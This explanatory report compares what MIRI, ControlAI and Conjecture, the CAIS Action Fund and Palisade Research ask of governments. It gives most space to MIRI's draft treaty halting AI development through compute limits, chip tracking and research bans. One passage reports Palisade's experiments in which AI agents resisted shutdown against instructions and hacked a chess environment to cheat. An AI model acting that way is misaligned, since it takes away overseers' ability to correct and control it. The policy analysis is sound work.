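# What AI Safety Research Groups Ask of Governments: MIRI, Conjecture and ControlAI, the Center for AI Safety, and Palisade Research

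## Who are these organizations, and what can they ask a government to do?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. For most of the field's short history, researchers did technical work, such as mathematics and experiments on AI models, and published mainly for one another. Since about 2023, several of the field's organizations have also approached governments, with different requests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants states to agree to halt progress toward AI that outperforms humans. ControlAI, a campaign group with close ties to the research company Conjecture, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) focuses on AI chips and the misuse of AI. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, mostly supplies lawmakers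 with evidence.

### Alignment, superintelligence and training compute

Developers build a modern AI model by training a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, rather than by programming it line by line. The training procedure changes those numbers until the network's outputs score well. In a *Written statement* to a US Senate forum, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2023), said that anyone who looks inside the result sees only "trillions of fractional numbers" that somehow produce the output. Nobody can yet infer a model's goals from those numbers with any confidence. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. That last condition makes the problem unusual, because people can generally check and correct the work of a system less capable than themselves.

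Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines it by ability, as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. ControlAI's campaign page *Superintelligent AI* defines it by power, as "AI that is more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A system that beat every human at every task but ran on a few isolated machines would fit MIRI's definition but arguably not ControlAI's. Neither definition includes anything an inspector could measure while a company is still training the model.

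That is one reason why so many proposals fall back on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, roughly seventeen times as much.

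Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because it comes from chips, which are expensive, countable physical objects. Bourgon called it the main hard-to-obtain ingredient behind the growth in general AI capabilities. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and better training methods let later developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

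### The organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original goal, the opposite of its current one, was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people concerned with existential risk. In 2013 it began working on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and decide, and in 2017 it shifted to a more engineering-heavy program. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that this program had "largely failed".

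MIRI turned to policy in 2023 because, according to Bourgon's strategy update, hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time had declined, and politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Bourgon still thought policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but backed them because every other plan looked worse. At least one colleague disagreed, arguing in a footnote to the update that research remained MIRI's greater comparative advantage, and that technical work on safety standards would do more to persuade officials than philosophical argument aimed at the public. MIRI also went some way in that direction, and *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced a new team for the technical side of AI governance. By December 2025, MIRI was supporting only "a small amount" of in-house alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Its median budget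 for 2026 put $3.2 million into outreach and $2.3 million into research, which includes most of its governance work.

MIRI's legal form limits how much of that money it can spend on lobbying. It is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, so its donors can deduct their gifts, but lobbying can make up only a limited part of its activity. In the discussion thread *I’m excited to see MIRI focus more on public communications*, a MIRI employee explained that the limit covers salaried staff's time as well as other spending. The employee thought MIRI was therefore unlikely to have a whole policy division, and said that it gives technical advice to other groups instead.

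In 2022, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a for-profit alignment research organization headquartered in London. Most of its early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built large language models and released them openly. Conjecture's EA Forum entry lists venture funding from Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, among others. Its initial research agenda, as summarized in the Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)*, covered new ways of reasoning about language models, the history and philosophy of alignment, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network's internal numbers compute. In March 2023, Leahy signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. Around the first international AI Safety Summit that November, he worked with ControlAI to press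 governments for a longer pause.

In March 2026 Leahy, Conjecture's founder, announced that the project was drawing to a close and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised. ControlAI now names him as its US Director, so it is the place to look for his current political position.

ControlAI is a campaign organization without an alignment laboratory. Its links to Conjecture are mostly through people. Andrea Miotti, its founder and chief executive, previously worked on policy at Conjecture, and ControlAI's *About Us* lists Adam Shimi, who wrote one of Conjecture's early Alignment Forum posts, as a policy researcher. In Britain ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for nonprofits. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit for its purpose but whose donors get no tax deduction. Most of its work is direct persuasion.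 It drafts bills, helps citizens write to their representatives, and by its own count has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. The effort varies by country. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register lists Miotti as the only person lobbying directly and reports no lobbying expenditure for February to December 2025.

CAIS keeps research and lobbying in separate bodies. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the center in San Francisco in 2022 as a 501(c)(3). Its researchers test what AI models know and can do, and develop methods to make models harder to misuse. It became widely known in May 2023 for a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed along with hundreds of others. The Center for AI Safety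 Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), does the lobbying. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety duties for developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. The fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* calls for stricter export controls on AI chips and federal money for American chip manufacturing. It argues that the money is needed because China could invade Taiwan, where the United States gets nearly all its AI chips.

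Jeffrey Ladish, who had helped build the information security program at the AI company Anthropic, started Palisade Research in 2023. Impala's *Palisade Research*, a profile on a site about nonprofits, lists it as a 501(c)(3) with a 2024 operating budget of $1.5 million. Unlike MIRI, which turned to policy later, Palisade has worked to show officials what AI systems can do since its first year. It is best known for experiments in 2025 in which some AI agents resisted being shut down even when instructed otherwise, and sometimes cheated at chess by hacking the game environment. Its head of policy, Dave Kasten, is in Washington. Palisade describes its mission as helping people and institutions "build the understanding needed" to avoid permanent disempowerment by AI agents, which doesn't specify a policy for governments to adopt. It has made more specific requests in response to particular government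 proposals. Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-written reference site, records that in October 2024 Palisade asked the US Department of Commerce for stronger reporting rules for developers of powerful models.

### What a government can require

A law can apply to an AI developer before it trains a model, before it releases the model, or after the model has done harm. The measures below are listed roughly from least to most restrictive, but much depends on how a law is drafted. A harsh liability law can restrict a company more than a light form of chip control. Bourgon's 2023 Senate statement contains a version of most of these measures, and the examples are taken from it.

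**Transparency** rules require developers to disclose information such as safety plans, test results or serious incidents. They apply mostly around release and after something has gone wrong, and they leave the company free to decide what it builds.

An **evaluation mandate** requires a developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. The tests take place before release, or during training if the law requires interim tests. A reporting rule, by contrast, may not require any testing. Biden's executive order required developers to report the evaluations they ran but did not make clear whether they had to run any, and Bourgon pointed out that requiring only reports gives a company a reason not to test.

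Under **liability** rules, a developer must pay for harm its model causes, either in every case or only when the developer failed to take the care the law required. Courts apply these rules after the harm occurs, although the prospect of a lawsuit may change what a company does beforehand. Bourgon wanted Congress to make rigorous evaluations part of the duty of care, so that a developer who skipped them would be easier to hold responsible. Liability is of little use against human extinction, the outcome that worries MIRI most, because no courts would be left to enforce it.

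**Compute controls** require chip makers, exporters and data center operators to register advanced chips, refuse certain buyers or restrict what the chips can do. They apply before training, by determining who has the hardware. This category covers the widest range of proposals. At the mild end, Bourgon proposed a registry of each advanced chip's location, owner and use. At the strict end, he wanted the US government to explore an alliance that would confine all frontier AI hardware to a limited number of monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

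**Licensing** requires a developer to get official permission for certain models, either before training or before release, depending on the law. The company must wait for approval, whereas an evaluation mandate lets it proceed unless an official intervenes.

A **national ban** makes it an offense for anyone within a country's jurisdiction to develop a defined kind of AI system. It applies before training, so much depends on how the law defines the banned systems. Developers abroad can continue developing them.

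A **halt agreement** obliges every country that joins to stop the advance of general AI capabilities on its own territory and to let the others verify that it has. It applies before training. In practice it would also need several of the milder instruments, because a government that does not know where its chips are cannot show that they are idle. Bourgon's 2023 version was a coalition of countries that would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow it until scientists agreed it was safe, and that would use export controls to keep advanced chips from non-members.

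MIRI thus presented nearly the whole range of measures to the Senate at once, with the modest ones as first steps. Its headline position is now that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment. ControlAI is more selective about partial measures. It does not support policies that it thinks fail to address the extinction risk from superintelligence, such as moratoriums on new data centers.

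| Organization | Main demand |
| --- | --- |
| MIRI | An international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI |
| Conjecture | None of its own today; its founder now campaigns through ControlAI |
| ControlAI | A global prohibition on developing superintelligence, with national laws to match |
| CAIS Action Fund | Tighter control of advanced AI chips, with safeguards and reporting rules against misuse |
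| Palisade Research | No single headline law; stronger reporting rules for powerful models in 2024 |

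## What would MIRI's agreement to halt AI development require?

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which details MIRI's proposed halt in a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans large training runs, puts most AI chips under inspection and outlaws research that would make general AI more capable. People could keep using existing AI models. The halt might last decades, because Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. They offer the draft as an illustration for negotiators to rework, and they call its numbers guesses.

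### From a licensing office to a treaty

When Bourgon addressed the Senate in 2023, the domestic measure he most wanted was a new federal office with the power to license frontier AI development. He proposed that, until Congress created one, companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had just announced. The institute could stop development if the results revealed a national security emergency. Bourgon already wanted an international coalition against smarter-than-human AI, but parts of how it would work still needed research. He asked Congress to study whether powerful chips should sit in large data centers where governments can enforce rules on their use. He also wanted funding for research into how an inspector could tell whether someone was using a cluster of chips to develop AI.

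The following May, MIRI (2024) was still working on domestic proposals, and sent Senator Mitt Romney's office comments on a framework for reducing extreme risks from AI. By September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the emphasis had shifted to a treaty. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, MIRI writes that members of Congress had asked for specific legislative proposals. It distinguishes laws that Congress could pass more easily, which would mostly be stepping stones, from harder ones that would address the core problem. MIRI had "much more to say" about the harder ones, and offered the draft treaty.

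The November report contains a version of that treaty. This version requires chips to be concentrated in monitored data centers within 120 days, a measure Bourgon had asked Congress to study. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published that May, keeps the same limits.

### Who would run it

Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The draft agreement therefore starts with these two countries, the leading AI powers, and is meant to expand worldwide.

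An Executive Council would set policy and the budget, and could act only when all its members agreed. At first, its only members would be the United States and China. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and decide which research is off limits, subject to a veto by any council member. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could invite some of them into its discussions, but they would have no vote unless the council made them members.

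Countries would have a material reason to join, because members could own AI chips under supervision, while non-members would normally be unable to buy chips or the equipment for making them. Taiwan needs special treatment because of its chip factories and its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear weapons, in which Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

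The draft's working definition of superintelligence is an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is no easier to measure during training than the earlier definitions, so under Article II the coalition will assume that any developer who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the agreement depends much more on its compute limits than on its definition of superintelligence.

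### How large a model could anyone train?

The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require permission for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would not need permission. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, a developer with 10 trillion tokens of training data could build a model of at most about 17 billion parameters without exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP. Biden's executive order only required developers to report runs, and its threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times higher. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded the ban's threshold in mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

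Existing AI models would stay in use, but the agreement would bar anyone from training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Developers have openly released the weights (the adjustable numbers) of many such models. Governments cannot take those weights back, but they can still try to prevent large modifications, because these require many chips.

Before training in the permitted band, a developer would give the Technical Body its training code, an estimate of the compute and supervised access to its data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. During training, the Technical Body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. It could also exempt safe activities such as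 medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They instead set a compute limit below the level at which they expected danger with 2025 algorithms, to leave some room for algorithms to improve.

### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors can only enforce a limit on training if they know where the chips are. The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few private individuals own nearly that much computing power, which MIRI compares to what a well-funded university lab might have.

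Each state would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and bring them into monitored facilities. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Even a broken chip would count as working until someone destroyed it under supervision. Private owners could keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud computing customers do.

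New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

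Inspectors would also have to check what people do with the chips. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow network connections, which would let the chips run existing models but make large-scale training impractical. They could also install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a job to see whether it matches what the owner declared. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

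### How long would the largest unregistered cluster need?

The limit of 16 H100s makes sense only alongside the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about twice as many in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that some developers use for training. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve half their theoretical speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The largest cluster that could legally go unregistered would then manage

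16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

It would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban starts. With 16-bit arithmetic, both would take twice as long. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore easily do a training run that should have been reported, but would need years to train a prohibited new model.

The limit on further training of existing models would be harder to enforce. It is 10²³ FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in about 73 days. A group could download a powerful open model and train it past that limit on hardware that nobody had to register. This would be illegal, but inspectors would have no routine way of noticing it.

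The authors did the same calculation for larger clusters and set targets for how soon after the agreement takes effect governments should find them:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
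| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

For most cluster sizes, the target falls at about the time a hidden cluster would finish a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues' timetable fits the treaty's text less well, because it allows two years for the smallest clusters while Article V gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster. They concede that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, but that the limit may still have to fall to 8 chips.

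### Why the draft also bans research

These calculations assume that training methods don't improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated how fast they are improving. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then measured how much ability increases with compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a generation were trained with the same methods. They attributed the remaining progress at the frontier to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year.

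Suppose that some capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, a hundred times the draft's limit. At that rate, it will need only 10²⁴ FLOP after

log(100) / log(6) ≈ 2.6 years.

After about 5.1 years, the training would need 10²² FLOP. A developer could use that much compute without telling anyone, and the 16-chip cluster could finish the training in a week.

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement at all to fiftyfold a year, mostly because results differed between Llama generations, and they assume the same rate for small and large training runs. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which would lengthen the 2.6 years to 4.2, while a fiftyfold rate would shorten it to 14 months. All of these figures come from an industry that was spending heavily on research, and progress would presumably slow once governments restricted the chips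 that researchers use for experiments.

The first of the draft's two remedies is to lower the limits as methods improve. The Technical Body could test models from the permitted band to see how capable a model a given amount of compute can now produce. In an emergency, its director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall too. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a single H100 could do work that takes 16 today after about a year and a half, and MIRI estimates that an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Inspectors would soon need to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and possibly infeasible.

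To stop AI methods from improving, Article VIII would restrict research that would significantly raise the abilities of general AI systems or sharply cut the compute they need. It also covers ways of spreading training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. The Technical Body would sort restricted topics into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. The draft does not say which topics belong in which group, so the amount of research that would become illegal depends on the Technical Body's later decisions.

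Each country would set its own penalties, severe enough to deter researchers. The draft gives no figures, though its notes mention the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Monitoring the wider field would involve many more people, since about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences. MIRI's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which MIRI describes as early work, returns to the problem.

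Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it because AI could still improve through better algorithms if only compute were limited. The efficiency estimates support this argument. Without a research ban, the training limits would work for a few years at most, unless algorithms improved at a rate near the bottom of the estimated range.

### Enforcement and withdrawal

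A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. It can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the council agrees, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country.

Members could first respond to a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, Article XII would authorize cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. This would also apply to non-members, although they never agreed to the rules. The attacking state would have to limit harm to civilians, publicly explain its target and its conditions for stopping, and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.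 As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that states would act against such a threat with or without a treaty, and that clear rules would strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely.

A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, before it went, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It would then be subject to the same strikes as any other non-member if it tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and MIRI doubts that written commitments alone would stop a determined state. It mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's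 chips, but left them out of the draft.

### When would the halt end?

The treaty has no expiry date, and its articles contain no test for ending the halt. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait until the alignment field has a years-long record of solving the problems it works on, experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse are in place. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. Development might then resume in a single project under global monitoring.

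MIRI writes that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it cannot be confident that five years would be enough. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. MIRI replies that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that more capable ones might be misaligned. Its conditions for resuming development leave a great deal to judgment. A government that wanted to resume could argue that five years of good results were sufficient, and another could hold out for twenty. Because the council acts by consensus, the more cautious of the two powers could keep the halt in place for as long as both remained in the agreement.

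### Could the coalition catch cheating?

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, Scher (2025) acknowledged that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. Detecting a large training run is easier than knowing what people are doing with finished models, which the draft allows to keep running. Allowing this seemed acceptable in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much in building superintelligence.

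That judgment may already be out of date. In July 2026, according to the US think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They claimed that the companies were close to fully automating such research. If they are right, a company could do banned research by running an existing model in a monitored data center, and inspectors would have to look at the model's work. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI can do much of the work of developing AI, governments will need to control how models are used as well as how they are trained, and that controls on use would be more invasive. The current draft does not specify those controls.

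In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) argued that any treaty on superintelligence is vulnerable to defection, because whoever builds a broadly aligned system gains a tremendous advantage. He proposes that states publicly agree to punish any defector by more than it gained.

MIRI replies in part that a large secret project would be hard to hide. A data center with hundreds of thousands of H100s uses as much electricity as a small city, and its power lines are visible from space. Many people would have to know about such a project, and the draft agreement offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But Scher and colleagues concede that a project on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a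 complete register of chips would be hard to achieve even if governments were honest.

The rest of the reply depends on whether the cheater's system would be aligned. In Manheim's scenario, the cheater wins because its system is at least broadly aligned, but MIRI expects a system built in a hurry to kill everyone, including the cheater. A government that agreed with MIRI would have little reason to cheat. Article XII exists largely for governments that would still be tempted because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that they could control their systems.

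The council's voting rule also weakens the inspections. Because a challenge inspection needs the agreement of every council member, the United States or China could block one on its own territory. To compensate, the draft lets both countries run their own intelligence operations and gives them everything the Technical Body learns. Each could find out a good deal about the other, but if one refused an inspection, the other could respond only with sanctions or force.

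### Who would control the controllers?

Registering chips, tracking researchers and moving computing into a few facilities would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They propose to limit abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, making their use transparent and sharing control between countries.

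The comparison is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is fairly close. If it is distant or impossible, the treaty would impose surveillance immediately to prevent a danger that might never arrive. The safeguards also benefit the two leading powers more than anyone else. A university in Brazil that wanted to run 16 H100s for two weeks could need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The council could amend the treaty by consensus among its own members, so other treaty members could be bound by rules they had never accepted. They could leave, but only by giving up their large chip clusters.

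### Would anyone sign it?

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In 2025 they believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they warned that new methods could undermine it. They cite, for example, the recent move toward models that give better answers by computing for longer, which a limit on training does not directly restrict.

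MIRI answers the political objection by pointing out that many policies have gained support suddenly. A near miss, public pressure or better-informed politicians could change the situation quickly. MIRI describes a gradual path rather than expecting governments to adopt the whole draft at once. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. Next they would set up secure lines of communication and notify each other of major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, before turning the results into a binding agreement that other countries could join.

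This path is easier to imagine than immediate adoption, but it takes time, and the ban on research comes only near the end. If the earlier steps took 2.6 years and algorithms improved at the rate of the central estimate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then permit models as capable as those that need 10²⁶ FLOP today. The negotiators would have to set a much lower limit than the one in the draft and find much smaller clusters to enforce it.

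## What do ControlAI and Conjecture want banned?

ControlAI wants each country to make it a crime to develop superintelligence, and then to join a treaty that bans it worldwide. MIRI's draft instead starts with a treaty, which member countries would then carry out at home. ControlAI set out its demands in most detail in a bill it drafted for the British Parliament. The bill would also make it a crime to automate AI research. Earlier proposals from ControlAI and Conjecture limited training compute and relied on licenses and a joint international laboratory, but the bill includes none of these.

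### A plan for twenty years

In October 2024, Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten (now Palisade's head of policy) and James Newport published *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan for preventing human extinction from AI. They took the extinction risk as given and asked what would solve the problem for at least 20 years. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would pass laws and set up regulators to stop anyone from developing superintelligence during that time. In Phase 1, "Stability", international institutions would keep these controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. Phase 2, "Flourishing", would develop the science needed to measure intelligence and build powerful AI that people can control.

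Phase 0 contains four prohibitions, and *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI's 2025 brief for the British government, repeats them. The first three prohibit AI systems from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, breaking out of the environment their developers put them in, and improving or developing other AI systems. The fourth prohibits anyone from developing or deploying a system without a safety case, which is a robust argument that the system will not use dangerous capabilities.

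The ban on AI improving AI was the most contested. ControlAI fears a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems too quickly for people to supervise. The plan therefore barred AI from having "a major role" in improving AI, but let a coding assistant correct typos. *Note 1* (2024), a critique on a personal website, argued that any line between major and minor help would be either too strict to implement or too weak to be useful. For example, many programmers have an AI write a function and then edit it. They could have written it themselves more slowly, so it is hard to say when the help becomes major. The plan narrowed the rule to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimization rather than human-written code, but that includes nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT.

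ControlAI's brief also proposed three kinds of license. A developer would need a training license for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to submit a plan for reducing risks, including how it would shut down a dangerous system. A data center or cloud provider would need a compute license if its hardware could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, and would have to track its chips and check who its customers were. Someone building a product on a licensed model would need an application license, which would be approved automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

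By the figures in the previous section, 10¹⁷ operations per second is about 100 H100s, roughly six times the size of cluster that MIRI would let people keep unregistered. A facility just under the limit would need

10²⁵ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3.2 years

to reach the training threshold, even if its chips always ran at full theoretical speed. The two limits therefore fit together reasonably well. They are also much looser than MIRI's, because ControlAI would have licensed large models that MIRI's treaty would forbid.

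The UK's AI Security Institute, which advises the government on advanced AI, would have become the regulator. In the edition of the brief for other countries, ControlAI added that a regulator could revoke a developer's licenses, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. *A Narrow Path* called for such regulators to have adequate independence from politicians. Phase 1 could succeed only if China took part, and that independence would be hard to arrange there because the Communist Party oversees the regulators.

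### One laboratory for the whole world

Much of this plan goes back to papers Miotti wrote in 2023 while working on policy at Conjecture. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on developing advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means AI that matches or outperforms people at most tasks.) Member states would forbid everyone else from training models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit MIRI later chose for its treaty. Cloud companies would enforce the ban by refusing larger jobs.

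Hausenloy and colleagues wanted control before training because a model might become dangerous during training, before anyone could audit the finished system. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and look for designs that people could understand and limit. It would build more capable models only after proving the existing ones safe. If it could not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The laboratory would have no internet connection, and its scientists would undergo background checks and could be imprisoned for leaks. They conceded that so much centralization could slow safety research, and suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They did not address whether the proposed ban was politically feasible.

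*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), written for both ControlAI and Conjecture, added a middle tier between MAGIC's limit and a lower "danger threshold". A company could train a model in this tier if it first gave a regulator positive evidence that the extinction risk was acceptably low. A treaty draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil regulates models above 10²¹ FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). This threshold is a thousandth of MAGIC's limit.

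This put the burden of proof on developers. AI companies were then starting to adopt voluntary policies that let them keep building larger models until tests showed a dangerous ability. Miotti objected that companies in other hazardous industries have to prove safety first, as a nuclear operator must before running a reactor. But he acknowledged that AI experts do not know how to show that an advanced model is safe. Until they do, a rule requiring such proof is close to a ban.

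Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within twelve months of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *A Narrow Path* came out near the end of that period, when no treaty was close. It kept the joint laboratory, now called GUARD, but moved it to Phase 1, which comes after countries pass their own laws.

### Superintelligence as a threat to the state

The bill is ControlAI's attempt at such a law. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI released the text on September 7, 2026, and that Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the bill the next day. The government will not support it but is considering narrower measures, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent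 AI* (2026).

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written before the bill was introduced, defines superintelligence in Section 3 as any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant authorities. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

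This definition, like the one on ControlAI's campaign page, is based on an AI's power rather than its intelligence, so it might cover a system specialized for cyberattacks. ControlAI's 2025 brief used ability as its criterion instead, so its ban would have covered AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, even if that AI could not threaten the state.

"Circumvent" is also a much weaker word than "neutralise". Criminals circumvent the police whenever they avoid arrest. An AI system that shut down the electricity grid and stayed hidden from investigators could arguably meet the definition without being smarter than people at most things. It is unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one.

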